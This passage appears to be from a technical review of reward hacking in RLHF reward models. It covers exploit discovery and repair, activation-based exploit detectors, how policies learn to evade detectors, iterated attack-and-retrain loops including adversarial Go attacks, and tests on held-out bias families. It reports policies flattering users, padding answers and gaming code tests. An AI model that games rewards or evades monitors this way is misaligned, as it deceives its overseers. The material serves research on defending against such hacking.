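RewardHackBench's test set has 967 pairs, so the repaired RM-Mistral got 24 more right than its control, and the repaired Skywork model got 4 more. If two versions of a reward model disagreed on 100 pairs, a lead of about 10 could easily arise by chance. The lead for RM-Mistral is therefore probably real, but the one for Skywork is too small to show an improvement. The researchers trained the explainer with three random seeds but report no repeated runs of the repair. Scores for the same unmodified model can also differ between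 papers. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.8% for the original FsfairX on this test set, which is 15 more correct pairs than in the table.

None of the repaired reward models did better than its control in RewardHackBench's style category, even though that category consists of answers whose polish hides a flaw, which is close to what the six mechanisms describe. RM-Mistral's lead came from sycophantic answers (13 pairs), answers to a different question (11) and broken reasoning (7), and it lost 7 pairs in the remaining two categories. None of the six mechanisms is about answering the wrong question. Perhaps the repair pairs taught the reward model to attend more to substance in general, though a different sample of ordinary data could also have shifted the results in each category by a few pairs.

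The repair based on discovered mechanisms compares more favourably with training on named biases. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned FsfairX and RM-Mistral on general data mixed with examples of the flaws that RewardHackBench tests. Their results by category work out to about 78.3% and 80.2% overall, and the repair came within 2 points of both without using examples from the benchmark. On JudgeBiasBench, though, *BiasReducer* raised the scores of five reward models by an average of 6.9 points by editing them for attributes named in advance, compared with an average of 4.7 for the three repairs here. Only two reward models were included in both averages.

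It is also unclear how much the trained explainer contributed to the repair. Discovery tests every mechanism on the reward model, so a better explainer mainly reduces wasted tests. GPT-4o's mechanisms passed the two-way test on RM-Mistral 38% of the time, not far below the trained explainer's 43%. The researchers don't report any repair that started from GPT-4o's mechanisms.

### How unnamed were these biases?

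The explainer had no fixed list of biases, but the prompt for generating mechanisms mentions possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, redundancy, prestige language, confidence and validation. Three of the discovered biases, verbosity padding, polished prestige style and assertive decisiveness, closely match items in that prompt. Contextual mirroring overlaps with validation because it includes repeating the user's emotional framing.

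About a fifth of the explainer's training examples also came from two datasets built around known biases. One is the collection by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which covers five biases. The other is PreferenceHack, from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), which used GPT-4o-mini to make wrong answers longer, more structured or more positive in tone. Training on these pairs gives the explainer practice in recognizing these particular features.

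Scope broadening and quantified uncertainty are the mechanisms least likely to have been named before, though quantified uncertainty resembles the preference for specific numbers and technical terms that Zhou and colleagues test for in JudgeBiasBench. The RewardExplainer researchers didn't repair a reward model using these two mechanisms alone, so the gains could come entirely from the mechanisms that were already known.

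Language models also largely decide what counts as a bias. GPT-5.5 makes the final selection, and GPT-4o judges whether the chosen answer is still better. It isn't obvious which preferences should be selected. When the researchers summarized RM-Mistral's preferences over 100 other pairs, they got 15 mechanisms, including a preference for plain answers without digressions and another for background beyond the question. The preference for background is close to scope broadening, which is on the list of six and so counts as a bias on every prompt.

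Human labels limit what the language models can decide, because a mechanism has to come from a real disagreement with people. The procedure is therefore most convincing as a way to find which suspected biases a particular reward model has and describe them precisely enough to train against.

The "closed loop" in *RewardExplainer* runs from the reward model's scores back to the explainer. The researchers report only one round of repair, and they didn't search the repaired reward models for new biases or train a policy against them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) retrained a reward model on the exploits they had discovered and then trained a policy against it. They found that the retraining didn't prevent reward hacking.

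## Training a detector of exploits instead of retraining

A developer who has collected exploits can use them to train a separate detector instead of retraining the reward model. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), which Beigi and colleagues proposed in February 2026 and later revised, uses a small second network as the detector. A policy trained against the reward model then gets less reward for any response the detector classes as a probable exploit.

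The detector takes as input the reward model's internal activations, the 4,096 numbers that the model computes for a response before reducing them to a single score. When two responses get the same score for different reasons, their activations may still differ. Beigi and colleagues tested the detector on 500 good responses and 500 known exploits, all of which scored above 0.85. The reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the good responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The detector gave the good responses an average probability of 0.82 of being genuine, and the exploits 0.19. GPT-4, which had only the text, gave 0.78 and 0.34.

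### Training the searcher and the detector

In the first stage, a language model searches for exploits while the detector learns to recognize them. Reinforcement learning trains the searcher to maximize

$$R(x,y) + \lambda \log A(h)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $h$ stands for its activations and $A(h)$ is the detector's probability that the response is genuine. With the researchers' $\lambda$ of 0.5, a response that the detector rates 0.82 loses 0.10, and one that it rates 0.19 loses 0.83. The detector gets one update for every five of the searcher's. It learns from the searcher's exploits and from good responses that the researchers validated against a ground truth for each task.

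This objective doesn't specifically reward bad answers, since a good answer also scores high and passes the detector. Adv-RM uses a second reward model to push its attacker toward poor responses, but ARA relies on reward hacking emerging on its own during training. It mostly does, with a reported yield of verified exploits of 0.71. Training the searcher on the policy's second-stage reward, $R \cdot A^\gamma$, lowered the yield to 0.44. The paper attributes the drop to good answers also earning a high reward under that formula, but the same is true of the first one.

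The size of the feedback may be a better explanation. Suppose the detector catches an exploit that scores 0.9 and rates it 0.01. A change that raises the rating to 0.02 adds 0.35 to the searcher's logarithmic objective, but only 0.0003 to the product when $\gamma = 2$. With the logarithm, a searcher that keeps getting caught can therefore learn which changes help.

### Why old exploits stay in the training data

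Suppose the searcher first learns to flatter the user. The detector learns to recognize flattery, so the searcher switches to padding its answers. If the detector then trains only on padded answers, it may stop recognizing flattery, and the searcher can return to flattering the user. ARA therefore keeps up to 1,000 earlier exploits in a *replay buffer* and mixes them into the detector's training.

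The problem also occurs in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) show a generator that should cover eight clusters of points but produces only one at a time. The discriminator drives it from cluster to cluster until it returns to the first, which the discriminator no longer classifies as fake. They attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones.

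Training against an opponent's past behavior helps in such games. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports that adding a single old fake example to the training data made training much steadier in a very simple GAN. *Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) trains each network against a mixture of its opponent's past versions.

ARA's results also suggest that remembering past exploits matters. Shrinking the buffer from 1,000 exploits to 250 raised the final policy's rate of sycophancy from 36.4% to 40.7% and its rate of cheating on programming problems from 18.4% to 25.0%. Enlarging the buffer from 1,000 to 2,000 made almost no difference, perhaps only because these tasks have few kinds of exploit. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* warns that the number of examples needed to represent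 past behaviour grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a searcher with more varied exploits could need a far larger buffer.

### How the detector changes the reward

In the second stage, a policy trains on the gated reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\, A(h)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how severely a low rating cuts the reward. The researchers use 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code. The first two rows below use the averages from the test with 1,000 responses, and the last two are invented:

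| Response | Score | Detector's rating | Gated reward ($\gamma = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical good answer | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Typical exploit | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Exploit that the detector misses | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Good answer in an unusual style | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

ARA penalizes moving away from the starting model, with a $\beta$ of 0.05. If the starting model would write the typical good answer and the typical exploit equally often, the ideal policy without the detector writes the good answer only 1.5 times as often as the exploit. With the detector, the ratio rises to about 110,000. But the exploit in the third row gets a higher reward than the good answer, and the good answer in the fourth row loses nearly all its reward.

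Multiplication also makes the zero point of the scores matter, although adding a constant to every score doesn't change a reward model's training loss. If scores were negative, the gate would favor exploits. An exploit with a score of −2 and a rating of 0.19 would end up at −0.07, far above a good answer with the same initial score. The scores therefore have to be positive, as they seem to be in these experiments.

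### Results on three tasks

The three tasks are answering questions without sycophancy, summarizing without padding, and solving programming problems without gaming the tests. The researchers measured real quality by helpfulness, by overlap with a reference summary and by the share of programs that passed hidden tests. The first version of the paper reports these results for Llama-2-7B, with three random seeds:

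| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) | Hidden tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.2 | 41.3 | 148 | 4.2 | 28.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.4 | 76.8 | 347 | 61.3 | 34.2 |
| With a penalty for drifting | 58.3 | 68.2 | 268 | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| With InfoRM | 47.2 | 62.1 | 208 | 39.8 | 33.1 |
| With ARA | 38.4 | 77.2 | 162 | 19.6 | 35.8 |

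The other methods reduced hacking but lost some of the gain in quality, while ARA kept all of it. Sycophancy and length ended close to their starting values, but code gaming, at 19.6%, was still more than four times as common as before training.

The revised version covers three models and includes the comparison that matters most for search-and-retrain loops. The researchers retrained the reward model on the exploits their own searcher had found, so the two methods differ in how they use the exploits and not in which ones they have. These are the rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, together with some weaker versions of the detector:

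| Method | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| Retraining on ARA's exploits | 43.1 | 32.3 |
| ARA | 36.4 | 18.4 |
| ARA, searcher with little reason to evade ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 43.0 | 29.6 |
| ARA, detector without its contrastive loss | 40.6 | 26.2 |
| ARA, detector without its projection head | 45.5 | 37.9 |

ARA beats Adv-RM by 11.2 points on sycophancy. Retraining on ARA's exploits accounts for 4.5 of those points, and the detector accounts for the other 6.7. On code gaming, the detector accounts for 13.9 of the 18 points. One possible reason is that a retrained reward model has to use the same score to rank ordinary answers and to reject exploits. In REFORM, fine-tuning on failures alone damaged the ranking of ordinary answers, which a separate detector can't do.

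The last three rows are evidence against concluding that detectors are generally better than retraining. The contrastive loss trains the detector to represent exploits similarly to one another and differently from good answers. Without the projection head, an extra part of the network, ARA did worse than retraining on both tasks. With a searcher that had little reason to evade the detector, ARA did no better than retraining on sycophancy. Careful design therefore matters at least as much as the choice between the two approaches. The researchers also set $\gamma$ for each task to the best value from their own sweep, which favours ARA unless the retrained reward model was tuned comparably.

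### Exploits and defences on other tasks

None of this required a description of flattery or padding, but the tasks were built around biases that everyone already knew. The experiments on transfer between tasks come closer to the question of unnamed biases. The researchers trained a searcher on one task and measured how often it hacked the others. These rates for Llama-2-7B are in percent:

| Kind of hacking measured | Before training | After training on sycophancy | After training on length | After training on code |
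|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2 | 72.4 | 41.8 | 58.7 |
| Length bias | 8.1 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 31.4 |
| Code gaming | 4.2 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 61.3 |

Training on code alone raised sycophancy by 22.5 points, although the searcher was never rewarded for flattery. If this holds more widely, an exploit that nobody has named can make familiar faults worse on unrelated tasks, and a sudden rise in sycophancy during training on code could serve as a warning. Alternatively, long training against any reward model may damage the language model and make it more agreeable. Training a searcher for just as long on programming problems with tests it can't game would help distinguish these explanations. When the searcher was trained on all three tasks, only length bias rose above its highest rate in the table, so the effects didn't simply compound.

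Detectors transferred less evenly. A detector's AUC is the probability that it rates a random good response above a random exploit, and guessing would score 0.5. The sycophancy detector had an AUC of 0.82 on its own task, 0.77 on length bias and 0.58 on code gaming. The length detector had 0.79 on its own task, 0.75 on sycophancy and 0.55 on code gaming. The code detector had 0.84 on its own task but only about 0.6 on the other two.

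Policies trained with a detector from another task still hacked less. The published rates imply that each detector removed the following share of the increase that ordinary reinforcement learning causes. The last row gives the same figure for the penalty for drifting, which uses no detector:

| Detector trained on | Sycophancy | Length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 94% | 85% | 23% |
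| Length bias | 84% | 93% | 17% |
| Code gaming | 49% | 51% | 73% |
| (Penalty for drifting only) | 39% | 40% | 22% |

Detectors trained on sycophancy or length bias protect against the other bias almost as well as against their own. For code gaming, the detectors from other tasks did no better than the plain penalty, and there is reason to doubt that they recognized any exploits. A detector that rated every response 0.6 would multiply all rewards by 0.216 at $\gamma = 3$. This affects the ideal policy in the same way as making the penalty for drifting 4.6 times as strong, so the policy would hack less even though the detector couldn't tell an exploit from a good answer. A constant detector like this would have been a useful control.

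The detector might therefore catch an unnamed bias that resembles one it has learned, as a bias toward needless background resembles a bias toward length. It might miss a bias toward triple spaces or invented quotations, and a developer can't check whether a bias nobody has found resembles a learned one. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit for language models trained to detect reward hacking from text. Training improved their average performance on five of six held-out datasets, but the gains didn't carry over between free-text and multiple-choice tasks.

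The method also needs good responses that have been validated, which limits the tasks it can cover. Code can be checked with hidden tests and a factual answer can be checked against the correct one, but nothing similar exists for advice about a difficult colleague. For such tasks, a developer could use responses that people preferred as the good examples, but these would contain the lists and flattery that people like, and the detector would learn to treat both as signs of a genuinely good response.

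### A frozen detector and a policy that keeps learning

The searcher and the detector are trained together, but the detector is frozen before the policy is trained. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, identifies this as a general weakness of fixed evaluators, because the policy's responses move away from the data on which the evaluator is reliable. The gate also strongly rewards the policy for fooling the detector. With $\gamma = 2$, raising the detector's rating by 1% increases the reward by about 2%, twice as much as raising the score by 1%.

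*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that policies learn to evade even accurate detectors, and that a detector's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it keeps working during training. The paper distinguishes between policies writing exploits that the detector misjudges and policies changing their own activations so that a detector reading them no longer flags the exploits. ARA's detector reads the activations of a frozen reward model, which the policy can change only by writing different text, so only the first kind of evasion is possible.

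Some frozen detectors keep working when a model is trained against them. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model with a penalty from a detector that read the model's activations. In one setting, 1.5% of passing solutions cheated, compared with 85.1% without a penalty. A detector based on word frequencies failed under the same kind of training. Its AUC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 within 240 steps as the model learned to cheat in code with hardly any comments, and cheating climbed back to 46% of passing solutions. The activation-based detector, which was not used in that run's training, still flagged 96% of the cheats.

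Jiang and colleagues had labelled examples of the shortcuts they wanted to catch, and their runs lasted at most 360 steps. ARA's detector has to recognize any exploits the policy develops after the searcher has stopped, and the code gaming that remained suggests that the detector missed some.

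## What happens over many rounds of attack and retraining

Adv-RM stopped after two rounds of attack and retraining. More rounds might produce a sound reward model, or the policy might just find another exploit after each repair. The most detailed records of repeated rounds come from reward models updated with newly labelled responses and from Go-playing programs.

### What would count as convergence

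Convergence could mean that a particular attacker no longer finds exploits. It could also mean that no attacker with a given amount of computing power finds any, or that a developer can train a policy on the reward model without reward hacking.

One attacker's failure is the easiest of these to check, but it is weak evidence. Suppose an attacker tries 128 prompts, the number in Adv-RM's synthetic setting, and never succeeds. If its success rate were $p$, it would fail every time with probability $(1-p)^{128}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is 2.3%. The developer can be 95% confident that this attacker succeeds less than 2.3% of the time, but another attacker could still succeed every time.

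Rare exploits are also easy to miss. If an exploit appears in 1 of every 1,000 sampled responses, a search through 1,000 samples misses it with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. Policy training draws many more samples. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which studies policies trained on the scores of LLM judges, each run has 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, or 76,800 responses in total. At a constant rate of 1 in 1,000, a policy would write the exploit about 77 times in such a run, and training could reinforce any of those responses. The policy may also fail to learn an even rarer exploit. In one run, it wrote only 5 responses from the exploit family under study, and the exploit never became common. A search through 1,000 samples would miss an exploit that rare 94% of the time.

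*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness as the least computing power any attacker would need to train an opponent that wins a chosen share of games. The same definition works for reward models if exploits replace wins. A successful attack shows that this minimum is no higher than the computing power the attacker used, but a failed attack doesn't show that more is needed, because a better method might have succeeded with less.

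Whether a policy can train without reward hacking depends on the training settings as well as the reward model. *SimHack* (2026) records the first training step at which at least half of a policy's responses are hacks. A policy that hacks more often before training can take much longer to reach that step than one that hardly hacks, and the same starting policy reaches it at very different times under different settings. A run without reward hacking is therefore evidence about the settings used, and a longer run or a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy could still lead to hacking.

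### Why attack and repair can go in circles

A reward model retrained only on the latest exploit can become vulnerable again to an earlier one, just as ARA's detector could without its replay buffer. Suppose the reward model slightly favours long answers, so an attacker pads its responses. After retraining on the padded answers alone, the reward model prefers whichever answer is shorter, and the attacker switches to one-line answers that leave out the substance. Retraining on those alone makes padding work again.

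Training on all past exploits breaks this circle. Take a reward model that can detect only which of two responses is longer. If the attacker has used padding in $a$ rounds and one-line answers in $b$ rounds, with equally many pairs from each round, the bonus for being longer that fits the data best is

$$\ln\frac{b}{a}$$

The attacker always uses the exploit that the current bonus favours, so the two counts never differ by more than one. The size of the bonus or penalty is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ after 3 rounds, $\ln(6/5) \approx 0.18$ after 11, and about 0.10 after 21. The swings shrink because each new round is a smaller share of the data. A real reward model also has the content of the responses as input, and once length no longer predicts which response is rejected, it has to use the content to lower its loss.

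This is a small case of *fictitious play*, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. These averages provably approach an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, if the two players have exactly opposed interests and a finite number of strategies. Another approach keeps a set of strategies for each side and repeatedly adds the best reply to the opponent's current mixture. If both sides can always find the best reply, this process must end, because eventually there is nothing new to add.

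Reward models meet these conditions poorly. The number of strategies is finite but enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{2500}$ possible responses of 500 tokens. Reinforcement learning finds good replies but not necessarily the best one. The two players' interests aren't exactly opposed either, since Adv-RM's attacker also earns reward when the second reward model underrates a good answer. The guarantee for fictitious play covers the average over all rounds, while a developer normally uses only the latest reward model.

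Even a true equilibrium can contain exploits. At equilibrium, the reward model's worst-case performance is the best that this kind of model can achieve, but if it can't distinguish a sound proof from a flawed one, some flawed proofs will still score well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* discusses APO, which treats training as an alternating game between reward model and policy, and warns that such adaptation may settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

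### Four rounds with fresh labels

The oldest kind of repeated retraining doesn't deliberately look for exploits. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where there were few training examples. They therefore trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They proposed repeating this indefinitely. They also collected data from several versions of the policy at once, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied.

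The new data helped in a controlled test of two policies, whose reward models were each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first reward model used only the original data. The second used equal parts original data, comparisons between the best of several sampled responses, and comparisons between responses from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. However, the final reward model agreed with people on 74% of the original comparisons, 70% of those between selected responses and only 67% of those between responses from trained policies. Bai and colleagues take the decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. The reward model was also least accurate on the kind of text that the next policy would write.

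The project also ran into trouble because its harmlessness data consisted mainly of bad examples. Many early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful of two responses, so the data had few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Giving the policy more prompts about ordinary helpfulness partly fixed this. A search-and-retrain loop that adds only exploits, all labelled as rejected, could also leave the data with too few good examples.

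Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward and labelled all the preference pairs. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models being trained had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a new reward model trained on the labelled pairs, and the policy trained on that model's scores for 6,000 steps. Most results are averages over eight random seeds.

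The gold reward rose each round, but the gains shrank and mostly levelled off after three rounds. Policies that had moved far from the starting model improved most clearly. In the first round, their gold scores turned negative once their divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the scores stayed positive as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Some over-optimization remained under every design. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full range of scores from the new reward models with the gold scores. The two grew apart again at high divergence in every round, fastest in the first.

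The researchers tried three ways of choosing the preference data:

| Training data for each new reward model | Pairs in round four | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds together | About 4,000 | Highest gold scores |
| A sample from all rounds | About 1,000 | Slightly better than the newest data alone |
| The newest round only | About 1,000 | Still much better than a single round |

Combining all the data worked best, but it also gave the reward model four times as many pairs. The fairer comparison is between the last two rows, where keeping old data had a small benefit. Circling may not have been much of a risk here, because every round added ordinary labelled pairs and not only examples of one exploit. Averaging the scores or weights of the reward models from all rounds worked less well than combining the data, though some of these averages came close with the larger reward models.

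Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, since a repaired reward model doesn't undo what a policy has already learned. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

If human labels replaced the gold reward, more rounds would bring the reward model closer to the labelers' preferences, including any preference for lists or flattery.

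### Nine rounds against a Go program

The program KataGo plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, although amateurs could easily beat that opponent. The opponent gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures the whole ring. A human player can quickly learn to avoid this.

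Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was already part of KataGo's own training. From December 2022, its developer started a small share of the training games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the ring attack. The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then a new attacker trained against the retrained program. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional architecture had caused the weakness.

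New attackers beat all three. KataGo looks ahead before each move, and the amount of search, measured in *visits*, affects how well it resists. Its play is already superhuman at 64 visits. The computing power in the table is the attacker's total as a share of the program's:

| Program | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's computing power | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
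| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks it into giving away two stones | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker in the series | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from outside the series | 512 | 5% | 81% |
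| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The two attacks on the December 2023 version of KataGo won 91% and 65% of their games. KataGo's developer added positions from both to the training data, and against the May 2024 version the same attacks won 0% and 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of what KataGo's own training took, and it won 75% of its games.

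In the nine-round experiment, keeping games from all earlier rounds in the program's training data prevented old exploits from returning. With at least 16 visits, each new version usually beat every earlier attacker. The next attacker typically won with a variation of the same trick, in which the ring or the stones inside it had a different size, shape or position. To a human these are all one attack with one answer, but the program learned to resist each variation separately, and its defense didn't generalize to new ones.

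The experiment also produced false signs of success. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against the programs they had trained to beat, so a developer who stopped at the first failed attack would have stopped by round 5. The ninth attacker trained for longer and beat the programs from all nine rounds, even when those programs searched extensively. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier attackers had probably got stuck and that the programs they faced were no more robust than the final one.

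Repeated retraining made attacks harder. The attacker from outside the series won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096, and a second outside attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 5%. But the repairs may have made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The final program lost 66% of its games against the version from before the nine rounds. Attacks also took far more compute than repairs, at 5,114 GPU-days in total compared with 282.

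### How Go differs from scoring answers

Go should be easier than preference learning in most respects. The rules decide who won, so every game comes with a correct label, whereas somebody has to judge whether a high-scoring response is poor. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, while an attacker on a reward model can write anything. Making a Go program harder to attack need not make it play worse, but a reward model that learns to penalize padding may start to penalize thoroughness. A Go program can also search longer when a position is unclear, whereas an ordinary reward model computes its score in one pass.

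Reward models have an easier task than Go programs in one respect. A Go program has to withstand any opponent, including one built to defeat it, but a reward model used in training has to judge the responses of a policy that isn't designed to find its faults. The policy's responses after optimization make up the *policy-induced distribution*, and the penalty for drifting keeps them fairly close to ordinary text. A reward model could be reliable enough on these responses for training without reward hacking, even if a determined attacker could still break it. Wolf and colleagues measured this kind of progress, which is why their results can be encouraging when those from Go are not.

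### Updating the reward model while the policy trains

Newer methods update the reward model during policy training rather than between rounds. *Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model and the policy together on mathematical problems. With a fixed reward model, the policy's accuracy on a standard test fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while its reward jumped to nearly the maximum. With joint updates, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. Joint updates prevented the collapse but hardly improved on the fixed reward model's best accuracy, much as Adv-RM mostly delayed a decline. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) also alternates between improving the policy and improving the reward model, which it trains on validated examples.

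*CoRe* (2026), a method for video generation, refits part of the reward model to the generator's newest outputs at every step. Its published algorithm doesn't keep old outputs, so the reward model could in principle become vulnerable to earlier exploits again. CoRe also keeps training the reward model on pairs of real videos, which may limit the problem.

For answers that nobody can check automatically, Baldo and colleagues leave the reward model alone and add penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and may write one new penalty for a behaviour that the reward model seems to overrate. Another model checks each response against the current list, and every match costs half a point. They tested this on a policy that acts as a clinical counsellor, measuring quality with MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations:

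| Training | Best MindEval score | Average over steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |

The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline from 0.30 to 0.08. The process found 20 behaviours in 200 steps. The rare ones disappeared soon after a penalty was added, but the common ones persisted at a low rate, so the list tended to grow. The method can react only after an exploit has appeared. For example, replies that began with "Okay" spread as quickly as they did without penalties until a penalty covered them.

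Baldo and colleagues then used the discovered behaviours to retrain the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, each with a rejected response that showed at least one of the behaviours and a chosen response that showed none. The reward model's accuracy on test data barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy trained on the retrained model's scores again improved on MindEval and then declined while its reward kept rising. Its exploits were mostly different from the earlier ones.

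This is direct evidence that a repair can shift reward hacking without ending it, though it comes from one round in one field. The way the researchers selected the pairs may have contributed, because each chosen response had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. Any bias not yet on the list would have helped responses qualify, so the new pairs may have strengthened that bias.

With written rules, as in Go, new attacks keep appearing even though the loop retains every past one. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a policy looks for profitable strategies under simulated regulations. Whenever it succeeds with a loophole, the system adds a rule that closes it and keeps all the earlier rules. Liu and colleagues report that this doesn't settle down, because each new rule redirects the search toward subtler loopholes.

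### When to stop

Few loops of attack and retraining stop because they have converged in any strong sense. *ARES* (2026), which searches for faults in a policy and its reward model together, stops by default after finding 4,000 vulnerabilities. Tseng and colleagues stopped when they ran out of computing power.

A developer who stops at the first failed attack may be misled by chance as well as by a weak attacker. Suppose retraining achieves nothing and the attacker's true success rate stays at 2% per attempt. A test with 128 attempts will still find no exploit 7.5% of the time. If the developer runs this test after every round and stops at the first clean result, there is a 54% chance of stopping within ten rounds. A larger test after the loop ends would help catch this mistake.

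Some loops measure how serious the remaining exploits are. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) repair rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring an answer. A language model writes an answer that satisfies the rubric but is as useless as possible, then writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. A repair counts as progress only if a new attack has a smaller lead over the honest answer than the last one. Dai and colleagues say they aim to improve the rubric rather than make it unbeatable, and after at most two repairs they use it in training even if the useless answer still beats the honest one.

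Another measure is how much computing power a new attack needs to succeed. The two outsiders that Tseng and colleagues trained tested the final program without access to the programs from earlier rounds. Developers of reward models could train such an attacker after every round, from several starting points, and record the computing power it needs. If that amount keeps rising, the repairs are working even though attacks still succeed, but if it stays flat, the loop is only replacing one exploit with another.

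## Testing on kinds of bias held out from training

A developer who retrains a reward model on padded answers can test it on new padded answers. A good result shows that the reward model now resists padding, but it is little evidence about biases that nobody has found. To learn whether the retraining helps there too, the developer has to keep a whole *bias family*, a group of related biases such as all those concerned with formatting, out of the training data. The developer then tests the reward model on that family as a substitute for an unnamed bias.

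Few of the methods described so far have been tested this way. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested mainly on kinds of bias that their training data already covered, as did Pathmanathan and Huang with REFORM.

### Leaving one family out

Suppose a developer has edited pairs for six families of bias: formatting, length, jargon, flattery, false authority and overconfidence. In a leave-one-family-out test, the developer repairs the original reward model six times. Each time, the developer leaves out a different family, trains on the other five, and tests on new pairs from all six.

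Suppose that accuracy rises from 60% to 85% on the trained families and from 60% to 64% on the held-out one. The share of the gain that transfers is

$$\frac{64 - 60}{85 - 60} = 16\%$$

If all six families had been in both the training and the test data, the test would have shown only the 25-point gain. The 4-point gain is the better forecast for a bias that nobody has found.

The starting figure should come from a control retrained on the same number of ordinary pairs, as in the RewardExplainer experiments. If that control reached 63% on both kinds of test, the repair itself would have added 22 points on the trained families and 1 point on the held-out one, so the held-out gain would be about 5% of the gain on the trained families.

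### Counting families instead of pairs

Suppose the developer tests 500 pairs from each family and finds these gains when that family is left out:

| Held-out family | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Formatting | 15 |
| Length | 6 |
| Jargon | 3 |
| Overconfidence | 1 |
| Flattery | 0 |
| False authority | −1 |

The average gain is 4 points. If the developer treats the 3,000 pairs as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5, and the gain looks real. But the developer wants to know how much the repair helps with a new family of biases, and there are only six observations of that, one per family. The interval calculated from those six gains runs from about −2 to 10. Testing 5,000 pairs per family would hardly narrow it, because most of the spread comes from differences between families. Without the formatting family, the average gain would be 1.8 points.

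Published intervals often treat the pairs as the sample, rather than the types of bias. In JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues report the share of a model's correct judgements that become wrong once they add a bias to the pair. For one reward model built on Llama 3.1, the figure is 26.6%, with an interval of 24.9% to 28.4% based on 2,381 judgements. But that figure averages nine types of bias, whose rates range from 9.3% for emotional tone to 43.1% for statements about race. Treating the nine types as the sample gives an interval of roughly 18% to 37%. The narrower interval is correct for these nine types, but the wider one is a better guide to a type that wasn't tested. Even the wider interval assumes that the nine are typical of all biases, and researchers tend to study the familiar ones.

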